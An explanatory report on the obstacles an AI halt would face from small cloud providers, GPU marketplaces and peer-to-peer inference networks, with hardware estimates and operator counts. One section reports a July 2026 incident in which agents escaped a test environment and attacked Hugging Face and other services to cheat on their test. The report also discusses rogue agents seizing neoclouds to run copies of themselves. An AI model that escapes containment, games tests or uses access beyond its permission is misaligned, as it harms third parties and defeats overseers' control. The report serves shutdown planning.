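# Small cloud providers, GPU marketplaces and peer-to-peer inference networks as obstacles to an AI halt

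## What a halt would have to stop and who runs the machines

In an AI halt, many operators stop running specified AI systems at once, either because governments order it or because companies agree to it among themselves. An operator is anyone who controls machines that run AI models, for their own use or for other people's. A few large companies, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), own most of the world's AI computing power. The rest lies with hundreds of smaller cloud companies, with marketplaces that rent out chips belonging to independent hosts, and with networks whose members lend their machines as volunteers or in return for cryptocurrency.

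These small operators hold a minority of the chips, but a halt's success may still depend on them, because a job that stops at a large company can start again at a small one. The number of small operators a planner has to reach depends mostly on which AI systems the halt covers.

### Weights, inference and open models

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Setting those weights is called training, an expensive process that takes thousands of chips weeks or months for a leading model. Running the trained model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer or a piece of code, is called inference. Inference can run on one server or a few, depending on the model's size, so it is much easier to move than training.

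Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, distinguish three activities that an authority might want the power to restrict: training, post-training (further training that adapts a finished model) and inference. They argue that if dangerous systems already exist, limits on training are much less useful and the authority has to concentrate on inference. Small operators matter in that case because many of them could run a leading model, though few could train one.

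Whether small providers have a model to run depends on whether developers release the weights of their models. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are those whose developers keep the weights and sell access over the internet. Open-weight models, such as those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, have weights that anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model can end everyone's access by switching off its service. If the developer of an open-weight model takes down the download page, copies that people have already downloaded will still work.

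### From the landlord to the user

Four or five companies may sit between the building and the person typing a question. The first is the landlord, which owns the land, the building and the grid connection. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* lists eight such landlords, including TeraWulf, most of them former bitcoin miners that already had the power supply.

The chips come next, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, along with the cloud company that rents them to customers. Often one firm both owns the chips and runs the cloud. CoreWeave, the best known of the neoclouds (newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips), does this. A leasing company can also own chips that another company operates. Modal, a New York cloud company, is closer to the customer in this chain and sells computing on which clients run their own code.

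Some businesses act as middlemen between cloud companies and their customers, and may own no machines. An API router such as OpenRouter takes a request for a given model and passes it to one of several providers, trying another if the first fails. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) A GPU marketplace matches renters of whole chips with independent hosts. A reseller sells access to models or chips that another company runs. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* shows that the research firm's map of the industry includes such middlemen, listing brokers, platforms and aggregators beside the hyperscalers and neoclouds.

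The user at the top can be a student or a company as large as OpenAI. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that rent GPUs from neoclouds. The size of the user is therefore a poor guide to the size of the company whose machines it uses, and a closed model from a famous developer may be running in a building that neither the developer nor a hyperscaler owns.

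This chain makes a halt difficult because the parties with the most power to stop the computation know the least about it. The landlord can cut the electricity but has little idea what the tenants' chips are computing. The router can see which model each request names but can only decline to pass the request on. A planner who acts low in the chain deals with fewer parties but also stops a great deal of harmless work. Acting higher up is more precise, but there are more parties to reach and more ways around them.

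### Four things a halt might be for

The narrowest aim is to stop one closed model, perhaps because testers have found that it gives real help with building weapons. In principle, the planner then has to reach only the developer. Routers and resellers that offer the model hold no copy of it, so their service ends when the developer's does. Some developers also let a hyperscaler serve the model from its own cloud, as Anthropic does with Amazon, which adds a few more operators to reach. The number grows large only if somebody has stolen a copy or if the developer refuses, in which case the planner must go to every cloud company that hosts the weights.

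Stopping one open-weight model is much harder, because a halt has to reach two groups. The first is the companies that serve the model today, and an investigator can find many of them by looking at who advertises it. The second is everyone who has or can get the file and can buy or rent enough chips. *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) describes a company that paid $13,200 a month for four of Nvidia's data-centre chips to run a DeepSeek model itself. That was about double its bill for Claude, and the set-up could not match DeepSeek's own list price either. At those prices, few firms would run the model themselves to save money. But the cheaper services would be the first to shut down in a halt, and a firm that badly needed the model might then be willing to pay $13,200 a month. The number of operators could therefore grow after a halt begins,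 because losing those services gives people a reason to run the model themselves.

A government might instead want to stop all advanced inference, whatever the model. It would then need a list of everyone who controls sufficiently powerful machines. This list is longer than the list of companies serving any one model, and it includes the hyperscalers, with all their ordinary customers. But each entry is simpler to check. Stopping one open-weight model while leaving the others alone requires finding out what each machine is running, whereas stopping all advanced inference mostly requires knowing whether the machine is on. Barnett and colleagues allow for a strict version, in which chips are switched off entirely, and a looser one that permits some verified work. Under the looser version, inspectors would again need to find out what each machine is running.

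How far the list extends depends on how "advanced" is defined. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave out consumer computers, unless capable models have already spread widely or dangerous work comes to need very little computing power. One practical reason is that they see no technological hurdle to monitoring or restricting computing in data centres, but judge that important parts of the method for consumer machines do not yet exist.

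The remaining aim is to stop copies of a model that an AI agent is running and that nobody controls. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. If an agent copied a model's weights onto outside machines and kept them running, the owners of those machines might not know. Most would presumably be willing to shut the copies down once told. The number of operators to reach is therefore hard to define. It could be one company or several thousand, and the planner would have no list to start from, because none of them had chosen to run the model. A voluntary agreement among operators would do little to stop these copies, and the threat of fines would help only by making owners check their own machines more carefully.

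These aims overlap in practice. An out-of-control agent might be running on an open-weight model, and a government that could not track down one open-weight model might decide to stop all advanced inference temporarily. But a measure that is ample for one aim can be nearly useless for another, and an estimate of the number of operators means little without a stated aim.

### OpenAI's agents on other companies' machines

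Some of this has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment that was supposed to have no open connection to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out onto the public internet on 8 July. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, also took part. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days on OpenAI's premises reconstructing what the agents had done. They counted roughly 1,200 agents sharing an improvised message board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's stock of open-weight models, because they were looking for ways to cheat on their test.

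Hugging Face was the main target. Agents were using its customers' accounts by 10 July and were inside its production systems from 11 to 13 July. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the blogger skybrian, quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half days of that period inside its infrastructure. From 9 to 13 July they also kept files in a user's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". On 12 July an agent fetched a private file through an application that a customer was running on Modal. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four services connected to the attack: one relay, one data store and two that the agents only read. The agents also used some free public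 web tools.

The Modal case matters most for small cloud companies. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet, with no login, and had built it to run code that strangers submitted. The agents never got beyond that customer's own container, the sealed-off portion of a machine in which a program runs, and Modal says that its platform held. That is good news about Modal's engineering, but little would look odd from the outside to anyone trying to find such agents, because the application was built to run strangers' code.

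For some days, nobody knew whom to order to stop. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know whose model had attacked it, or whether the model was closed or open. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI took about a week to notice. According to the dates in OpenAI's later report, eleven days passed between the first access to the internet and the 19 July alert that led to the discovery.

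Conditions for the shutdown that followed were about as favourable as they could be for stopping one closed model. OpenAI owned the weights, had no outside customers for the research model, and wanted it off. It blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that all work with that family of models had ended, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and inference connected with the research model, including models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model from some point in its training) that was still handling a little traffic. So a single willing operator needed nine days to shut down one family of models on its own systems. Planners should probably treat a report of full compliance in the first week of a halt with some caution, even from a company acting in good faith.

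Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models from commercial providers, but safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own infrastructure, which required no one's permission. A halt on that model in the same week would have required the victim of the attack to stop using it for the analysis, and an operator in that position might understandably not comply.

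Since the incident, OpenAI has been developing faster ways to stop its models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a new procedure in which an automated monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This would have helped in July, because the agents' models ran on OpenAI's machines throughout, even when the agents reached outside services. Switching off those machines on any day of the attack would have ended it. The procedure cannot stop a copy of the weights that is running elsewhere.

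Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, wrote in a post of 1 September 2026 that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity and that the next time agents go rogue "they'll try taking over a neocloud to run more copies". He asked neoclouds to strengthen their defences and companies with strong cybersecurity models to help them. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a review of the neocloud industry, reproduces the post at its start.

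*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses the July incident to distinguish kinds of rogue activity that people often confuse. Agents have now broken out of containment and into other people's systems. Full escape remains hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks it may be near. The July agents were trying to get a passing grade, and they used the outside machines to move and store data. Running a large model takes a server full of AI chips, far more than a storage account or a small container provides. Neoclouds have such servers, which is presumably why Sutskever named them, and Nanos and colleagues were tracking 323 GPU cloud providers by September. Anyone trying to stop an agent might have to check them all, because the agent would need only one with weak defences.

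## Identifying the hardware that can run a frontier-scale model

Anyone searching hundreds of cloud providers for a banned model can ignore most of their computers, because a leading model needs a great deal of very fast memory and few machines have enough. The usual machine with enough memory is a server with eight data-centre chips, joined by links so fast that they work almost as one. For most purposes, a planner should count these servers. But smaller machines can pool their memory over the internet, so a planner also has to judge how well they can run a leading model that way.

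### The memory that Kimi K2.6 needs

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) multiplied by the space each one takes. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, has 1 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, or half a byte, they take about 500 gigabytes (GB). An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB and can hold the model with over 600 GB to spare.

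vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a set of instructions from the developers of a popular open-source program for serving models, gives eight H200s as the hardware. Operators well outside the hyperscalers have such servers. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* explains how to run the model on one of them at a Bulgarian supercomputing centre. Vultr's *Kimi K2.6* gives customers of that cloud company a single command to start it on eight of the newer B200 chips.

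The 500 GB figure is a minimum, because developers usually leave some parts of a model at higher precision. The 4-bit file for the previous model, Kimi K2.5, which also has 1 trillion parameters, takes 591 GB, according to *Nvidia releases Kimi K2.5 NVFP4! (1T, 591GB)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. An older server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, so it could just hold such a file, with little room left for users' conversations.

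K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that saves a lot of computation but no memory. It contains 384 subnetworks, or experts, and sends each token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) to eight of them plus one that all tokens share. Each token therefore uses only about 32 billion of the model's parameters, which would fit in 16 GB of memory, less than a good gaming card has. But the next token may need a different eight experts, so the full set has to stay in memory, as AMD (2026) points out in a guide to running K2.6's successor.

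A gaming card with 24 GB of memory holds only a small part of K2.6. It takes at least 21 such cards to hold 500 GB and 25 to hold 591 GB, not counting working memory.

Users in the same forum thread estimated that five of Nvidia's small DGX Spark desktop computers, linked together, could also hold K2.5, and that eight would run it better. A Spark reads its memory at 273 GB a second, and each token requires reading about 16 GB of active parameters, which comes to about 17 tokens a second. One user expected that anyone coding with this set-up would spend most of the day waiting. By the same calculation, a single server with 768 GB of ordinary memory and no AI chips might manage several tokens a second for one person. That is too slow for a commercial service, but a register of AI chips would not include the machine.

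### What changes with Kimi K3.1 Pro

The largest open-weight model now available, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is nearly three times the size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, and anyone has been able to download it since early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, a model from July, so the hardware figures that engineers worked out for K3 should also apply to K3.1 Pro.

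The cloud company Spheron warns its customers that K3's file is about 1,561 GB, more than the 1,400 GB it would take at half a byte per parameter. Eight H200s cannot hold it, and eight B200s, with 1,536 GB, fall about 25 GB short. AMD went through the file piece by piece and found that it fits on eight of its own MI355X chips. Each chip loads about 205 GB of weights, and a conversation of a million tokens adds about 15 GB of working memory. That leaves more than a quarter of each chip's memory free. AMD tested the model only on 1,319 school maths problems, with conversations limited to about 16,000 tokens.

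vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) accordingly recommends either eight MI355Xs or eight of Nvidia's B300s. It would be a mistake to write that recommendation into a halt order as the minimum, because people have already run the model on less. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) includes a recipe for two linked H200 servers, while NVIDIA asks for 32 H200s, or four servers. The small cloud company Hyperstack went further back and ran K3 on 32 H100s in four servers, at $64 an hour, although the H100 was not on the official list. It did this on 28 July 2026, the day after AMD and vLLM published their guides.

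Older chips run K3 badly. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that H200s struggle with it, partly because the model is so large, but mainly because nobody has written well-tuned software for that combination. A halt that closed the newer servers would give people a good reason to write that software. Some of the relevant chips are also not American. TechNode mentions that Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems.

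One server is enough for a small group but not for a public service. Runpod, which rents out GPUs, recommends a single machine with eight B300s for evaluation and for internal use by a few people at once. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*, which replays the work of real coding agents, a B300 set-up handled about eight sessions at once when each received 62 tokens a second, and about one at 156. Missing a few servers may not matter much if the purpose of a halt is to end mass use, but missing even one could defeat a halt meant to keep a determined group from running a dangerous model.

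The threshold will also move. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), a Chinese business report, says that Moonshot plans to make its next flagship larger still and is developing a "Flash" version, a label Chinese developers use for faster and cheaper models. Size is also a poor guide to ability. Huxiu puts K3.1 Pro at about 55 points on a widely used index of model quality and K3 at about 44, though both need the same memory. An order that covers only machines able to hold 1,500 GB would have to be rewritten as soon as someone released a smaller model of equal ability.

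Outsiders cannot calculate what hardware the leading closed models need, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the models' sizes. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. Models with similar scores may still differ in size, just as K3 and K3.1 Pro are similar in size but score differently. A planner searching for stolen weights would have to ask the developer how large the file is, and should probably do so before any emergency.

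### Splitting one model over many machines

Owners of smaller machines can still help run a frontier-scale model through swarm inference, which splits the model across machines in different places. K2.6 has 61 layers, and every token passes through them in order. The first machine in a swarm holds the first few layers, the second holds the next few, and so on.

When a prompt arrives, the first machine turns each token into a list of 7,168 numbers, runs its layers on that list and sends the result to the second machine. Each later machine runs its own layers on what it receives and passes the result on. The last machine chooses the next token of the answer and sends it back to the first, and the process repeats. Each new token therefore has to pass through every machine in turn before work on the next one can start. Each machine also stores its own share of the conversation's working memory,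 which a replacement has to rebuild if that machine drops out.

The eight chips in a server instead divide every layer between them and swap results several times before moving on to the next. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method needs very fast links, which in practice confine it to one machine or a tightly connected cluster. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 on 192 configurations of data-centre servers and found that even there, communication took up 89% of the total time on average.

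In a swarm of 21 gaming cards, each in a different place, every token needs 20 handoffs along the chain and one more to return to the start. If a handoff takes 30 milliseconds, 21 of them take 0.63 seconds, so one user gets about 1.6 tokens a second. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer takes over ten minutes, and an agent that writes 500 tokens before each action would need about five minutes per action. SemiAnalysis measured between 15 and 202 tokens a second per user for K3, a much bigger model, on B300 and MI355X chips.

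Chen and colleagues give a formula that includes the other delays. In slightly simplified notation, the time per token is

*n* × (*c* + *r* + *B* × *D* / *S*)

where *n* is the number of machines, *c* the computing time on each, *r* the fixed delay of a handoff, *B* the number of requests that travel together, *D* the data per token and *S* the speed of the connection. By their figures, a gaming card needs 1 to 3 milliseconds per layer. If that holds for K2.6, computing adds between 0.06 and 0.18 seconds per token, and the swarm slows to about 1.2 to 1.4 tokens a second.

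A real swarm would probably need more than 21 of these 24 GB cards. Machines connected over the internet have to hold whole layers, and a layer of K2.6 takes between 8 and 10 GB, so each card has room for two. The swarm would therefore need 31 machines and would generate roughly one token a second. Cards with 32 GB, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, hold three layers each, so 21 would be enough. A layer of K3.1 Pro takes about 17 GB, so either card holds just one. A swarm running that model would need 93 machines and take nearly three seconds per token.

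A swarm can run faster if each machine holds several cards, because fewer machines means fewer handoffs. Three machines with eight 32 GB cards each could hold K2.6. At 30 milliseconds per handoff, network delay would limit them to about 11 tokens a second, which is slow but usable. Shorter distances between machines would also help. At 10 milliseconds per handoff, the original 21 machines would reach almost 5 tokens a second.

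A swarm can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in one pass. If each pass produced three tokens, the chain would run almost three times as fast. Chen and colleagues found that the extra data this method sends can cancel out the gain when many requests are batched. With batches of 32 requests, speculative decoding raised output from 104 to 117 tokens a second on a very fast network, but cut it from 95 to 75 on links of 250 megabits a second. A single user would send much less data and so would lose less.

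The data passed between machines is the other limit, mainly when the model reads a long prompt. Each token produces a list of 7,168 numbers at two bytes each, or about 14 kilobytes. Even a home connection of 20 megabits a second sends that in 6 milliseconds, so bandwidth hardly matters while the model is writing. But a prompt of 100,000 tokens, ordinary for an agent working through a large codebase, produces about 1.4 GB at every handoff, which takes nearly two minutes to send at 100 megabits a second. If every machine waits for the full prompt before passing it on, the answer starts after about 38 minutes. Sending the prompt in small pieces lets the machines work in parallel and could cut the wait to a few minutes.

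The swarm does this work once per conversation, since the machines store the results for text they have already processed, but it has to repeat part of the work whenever a machine leaves. K3 would be harder to run this way. According to AMD, it saves an extra set of results every 12 layers for later layers to use, and in a swarm these would presumably have to be sent down the chain as well.

### What Parallax and BloomBee have achieved

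People have been pooling their GPUs to run large models for several years. Petals, which dates from 2022, let volunteers do this with models such as BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. In *PARALLAX*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) credit Petals with showing that the idea works, but say that it assigned layers to participants without an overall plan, so the slowest participants often slowed everyone else down.

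Their own system, Parallax, assigns work in two stages. It first distributes the model's layers so that each complete copy uses as few machines as possible, all in one region. Then, for each request, it picks the fastest route through the machines available at that moment, combining layers from different copies if needed. The machines report their current speeds every second or two. When one leaves, its last report expires and requests take another route, as long as another machine holds the same layers. Removing a few hosts from such a network may therefore only slow it down.

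(Parallax has no connection with the training method of the same name from Chutes, a token-paid network that rewards hosts in cryptocurrency. The Chutes method is for training models, while the system here only runs them.)

Tong and colleagues tested Parallax on five machines with RTX 5090 cards and two with RTX 4090s. The machines, which they call volunteer nodes, were in data centres, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds between them. The only model tested was Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. At best, Parallax completed 3.6 times as many requests as HexGen, an earlier system, but that was only 0.40 requests a second. The paper also gives average response times of tens of milliseconds, which are hard to believe because one full answer needs hundreds of trips through the chain of machines. The unit was probably meant to be seconds.

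Chen and colleagues built their system, BloomBee, on top of Petals and focused on the network. BloomBee compresses data before sending it and splits each batch of requests into smaller groups so that the graphics cards can compute while data is in transit. It can also move working memory from the graphics card to the computer's ordinary memory, which in one test reduced the number of cards needed from three to two.

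Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests on a single cluster with deliberately slowed connections. At 20 megabits a second, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced 67 tokens a second, 1.76 times as many as Petals. They also ran one test over the real internet, with single cards in California, New Jersey and Canada, and got 108 tokens a second against 89 for Petals. The 67 and 108 are totals for 32 simultaneous requests, so each user would have received between 2 and 3.4 tokens a second. The researchers say they are aiming at work that can wait, such as processing large sets of documents overnight.

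The largest model in the BloomBee tests had 65 billion parameters and ran on four machines with two RTX 5090s each. K2.6 is about 15 times that size and K3.1 Pro about 43 times. The main BloomBee tests used sequences of only 128 tokens, far too short to show the cost of long prompts. Neither group tested a trillion-parameter model or hostile hosts, which could read the data passing through them or send false results down the chain. Tong and colleagues timed their planning software for up to 256 GPUs and found it quick, but they did not report what happens to users when machines drop out mid-request.

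The 30- and 32-billion-parameter models in these experiments ran at 8 or 16 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, either would take about 16 GB and fit on one gaming card, without a swarm. The experiments show that splitting a model over the internet works, but not that gaming cards can together run a frontier-scale model at a useful speed. The delay arithmetic suggests that they mostly cannot.

### Which machines belong on the list

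The table gives the number of machines that can hold each model's weights, which take up 591 GB for K2.6 and 1,561 GB for K3.1 Pro. Running either model requires additional working memory.

| Machine | Memory | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight B300s or MI355Xs | about 2,300 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Server with eight B200s | 1,536 GB | 1 | 2 |
| Server with eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 1 | 2 |
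| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 1, barely | 3 (Hyperstack used 4) |
| Machine with eight 32 GB gaming cards | 256 GB | 3 | 7 |
| Machine with one 24 GB gaming card | 24 GB | 31 | 93 |

Small cloud companies, universities and some marketplace hosts own machines of the first four kinds, which can serve a frontier-scale model alone or with one to three others in the same building. Machines full of gaming cards can serve one only by working together, and they make the most plausible swarm because so few are needed. A home computer with one card could contribute to a very slow swarm, but on its own it can run only much smaller models, of roughly 30 billion parameters.

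How much of this list a planner needs depends on the aim. A planner who wants to stop one open-weight model can read its file size on the download page and work out in a few minutes which machines can run it. For K3.1 Pro, the list should include sites with several older servers as well as sites with a single new one. To stop all advanced inference, it seems sensible to start with every eight-chip server from the H100 upwards, and to add machines with many gaming cards if there are enough inspectors. Single gaming cards could be left off at first, consistent with the exemption for consumer computers that Barnett and colleagues hope for.

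For a closed model whose weights have leaked, the list of hardware that can run it depends on a file size that only the developer may know. Hardware is hardest to identify when an agent is running the copies. An agent that needed to do a lot of work would look for an eight-chip server, so those are the machines to check first. But a copy that only had to keep running could do so at one token a second, and the weights can be stored on a single large disk in a computer with no AI chips.

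## Counting the operators a halt must reach

Most of the servers that can run a frontier-scale model belong to well-known companies. At the end of 2025, orders to five companies would have reached about 70% of the world's AI computing power. Reaching 90% would have required orders to perhaps 65 to 80 operators, and reaching 99% would have required orders to several hundred. The last two estimates are rough and assume that China takes part.

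### The five hyperscalers

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips from chipmakers' sales, company accounts and analysts' reports. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which are a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of an Nvidia H100. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

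Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, which leaves 5.8 million outside the five. About 16 million of the 20 million were running by then if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. A planner should still count the uninstalled chips, because their owners could finish installing them during a long halt. These figures exclude Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the time.

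The 71% is less precise than it looks. Epoch AI's newsletter put the same five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%. If they hold two-thirds, everyone else would hold 6.7 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the 71% figure implies by about the size of CoreWeave's whole fleet.

The hyperscalers' share may also have stopped rising. Nvidia told investors that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026. Anthropic, which has rented nearly all its computing power until now, ordered $21 billion worth of Google's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the first gigawatt of these, planned for 2026, would be about 600,000 chips. That is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. So the number of very large owners is growing, but only by a few.

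The world's computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. About 12 million H100-equivalents had reached buyers by mid-2025, so the total by mid-2026 was probably around 31 million. If the five's share held steady, about 9 million of those were outside the five. Epoch's breakdown by owner stops at the end of 2025, so the estimates below use that date.

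The five companies also own many data centers. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that just over 60 of the biggest sites account for about 27% of deployed computing power. That share is approximate because some of the sites are unfinished, but most of the chips must be in smaller buildings. A hyperscaler can presumably shut down its own machines remotely, but inspectors who wanted to confirm the shutdown in person would have to visit many sites.

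### Who owns the other 29%

Epoch can put a number on only some of the owners outside the five.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies, official purchases | about 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 550,000 | 3% |
| Tesla (September 2025) | 120,000 | 0.6% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 million | 16% |

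The CoreWeave figure is probably the most reliable. The company publishes its power capacity, and Epoch used this to calculate that about 781,000 H100-equivalents were running and the rest did not yet have electricity. As a check, Epoch calculated that such a fleet should earn $4.93 billion a year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

Epoch thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips in the last row. The other owners include companies that buy chips for their own use and research organisations such as the American national laboratories. Nvidia reports that about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue came from "sovereign AI", its term for projects that governments outside the United States support. But companies own most of those projects, and many of these companies are neoclouds, so listing sovereign AI and neoclouds separately would count many chips twice.

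The last row probably also includes the chips that smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export rules. Epoch estimates these at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. It assumes that none came from sales to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, and most seem to have passed through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. At the high end of the estimate, smuggled chips would make up nearly half of the row, and their owners have a reason to stay off any register. Epoch does not know how much these owners overlap with the Chinese companies that buy chips officially.

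Public announcements are a poor guide to how many chips are running. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks clusters of Nvidia chips by owner and separates running clusters from planned ones. For Grace-Blackwell, a recent generation, it found 100,128 chips running in July 2026, 308,640 being installed and 1.66 million announced. Counting all three groups would give a planner about 20 times as many chips as were running. The announcements include up to 600,000 chips for HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia and 260,000 Blackwell chips for a South Korean national programme.

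Public information also misses a lot of hardware. The index lists about 620,000 running Nvidia chips in total, while Epoch estimates that CoreWeave alone had around 520,000 at the end of 2025. National supercomputing centres publish exact numbers, so they are the easiest small operators to find. Private fleets are much larger, and outsiders mostly have to estimate their size.

### Two counts of the cloud companies

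SemiAnalysis' list of GPU cloud providers grew from 124 in October 2024 to 169 in March 2025 and 209 that November (*ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, 2025). By September 2026, Nanos and colleagues listed 323. They reviewed 77 of these, gave medals to only 19 neoclouds, and gave another 15 providers a "Participation Ribbon" for doing the bare minimum. These grades measure how well a provider serves customers who rent managed clusters, so a company with a poor grade may still own many chips. It is also unclear how much of the rise from 209 to 323 comes from new companies rather than a more thorough search by SemiAnalysis.

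McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* counts only "more than 100" neoclouds, with 10 to 15 operating at meaningful scale in the United States. Most of the gap with SemiAnalysis's count arises because McKinsey counts independent companies that rent out GPUs, while SemiAnalysis also includes hyperscalers and middlemen. McKinsey's count is probably older too, since its article is undated but its price history ends in 2025. McKinsey does not say how many chips qualify as "meaningful scale".

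The longer list is more useful for sending out halt orders, even though some of the operators on it own no machines, while the shorter count is a better guide to where the chips are. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. The company benefits from that claim, but a quick check by Epoch also found no other neocloud close to it in size. If the estimate holds for chips, the next 15 own fewer than 57,000 H100-equivalents each on average.

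SemiAnalysis' reviews also suggest that the GPU rental market is concentrated. SemiAnalysis expected its first rating, of 26 providers, to cover 90% of the market by volume. In *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) put the coverage of their 84 rated providers at 95%. Adding 58 companies therefore raised coverage by five percentage points, and the 125 providers they tracked but didn't rate shared the remaining 5%, or about 0.04% each on average. These percentages include the hyperscalers' clouds but exclude the chips that companies such as Meta and Tesla keep for themselves.

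### Hosts on marketplaces and token-paid networks

These counts provide little information about people who rent out a few machines through marketplaces such as Vast.ai or networks that use cryptocurrency, such as Akash, io.net, Gonka and Chutes. Epoch AI has no separate category for these hosts. It also estimates Nvidia ownership from data-centre sales, which leaves out the gaming cards that some of them use.

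Counting each marketplace host as an operator could make the number of operators much larger while adding little computing power. Suppose a marketplace had 1,000 hosts, each with one eight-chip H100 server. Together they would own 8,000 H100s, or 0.04% of the world total, but they would outnumber the companies on SemiAnalysis' list three to one. A planner could treat the marketplace as a single operator instead, which is quicker, but the hosts would still have their machines after the marketplace closed.

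Gaming cards would matter by this measure only in very large numbers. An RTX 4090 is rated for about a third as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so about 600,000 of them would equal 1% of the world total. Even that understates the number needed, because the card's small memory limits it more than its speed does.

Planners should treat the total a network advertises as an upper limit. It may include every machine that ever registered, while a live dashboard may show far fewer online and fewer still doing paid work. A host can also list the same machine in two places. If a network pays hosts according to the hardware they report, some will be tempted to report hardware they do not have. The safest figure is the number of machines that have recently finished a job for a paying customer.

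### Several companies, one set of chips

Companies at every level of the industry rent from each other, so the same chips can appear several times in a list of capacity. At the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave. Marketplaces also offer neoclouds' spare chips alongside those of independent hosts.

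Epoch avoids this by assigning each chip to the company that owns it, however many others use it. That is usually the right choice for a halt too, because the owner can switch off a machine when a tenant refuses to. If Microsoft obeyed a halt order, its work on rented neocloud chips would stop, but the neocloud could then offer the idle machines to somebody else. A planner therefore has to reach the neocloud even if its only customer has already complied.

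Control can also shift a great deal with little change in ownership. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. An ownership table would still list the site under xAI, although a competitor now decided what ran there.

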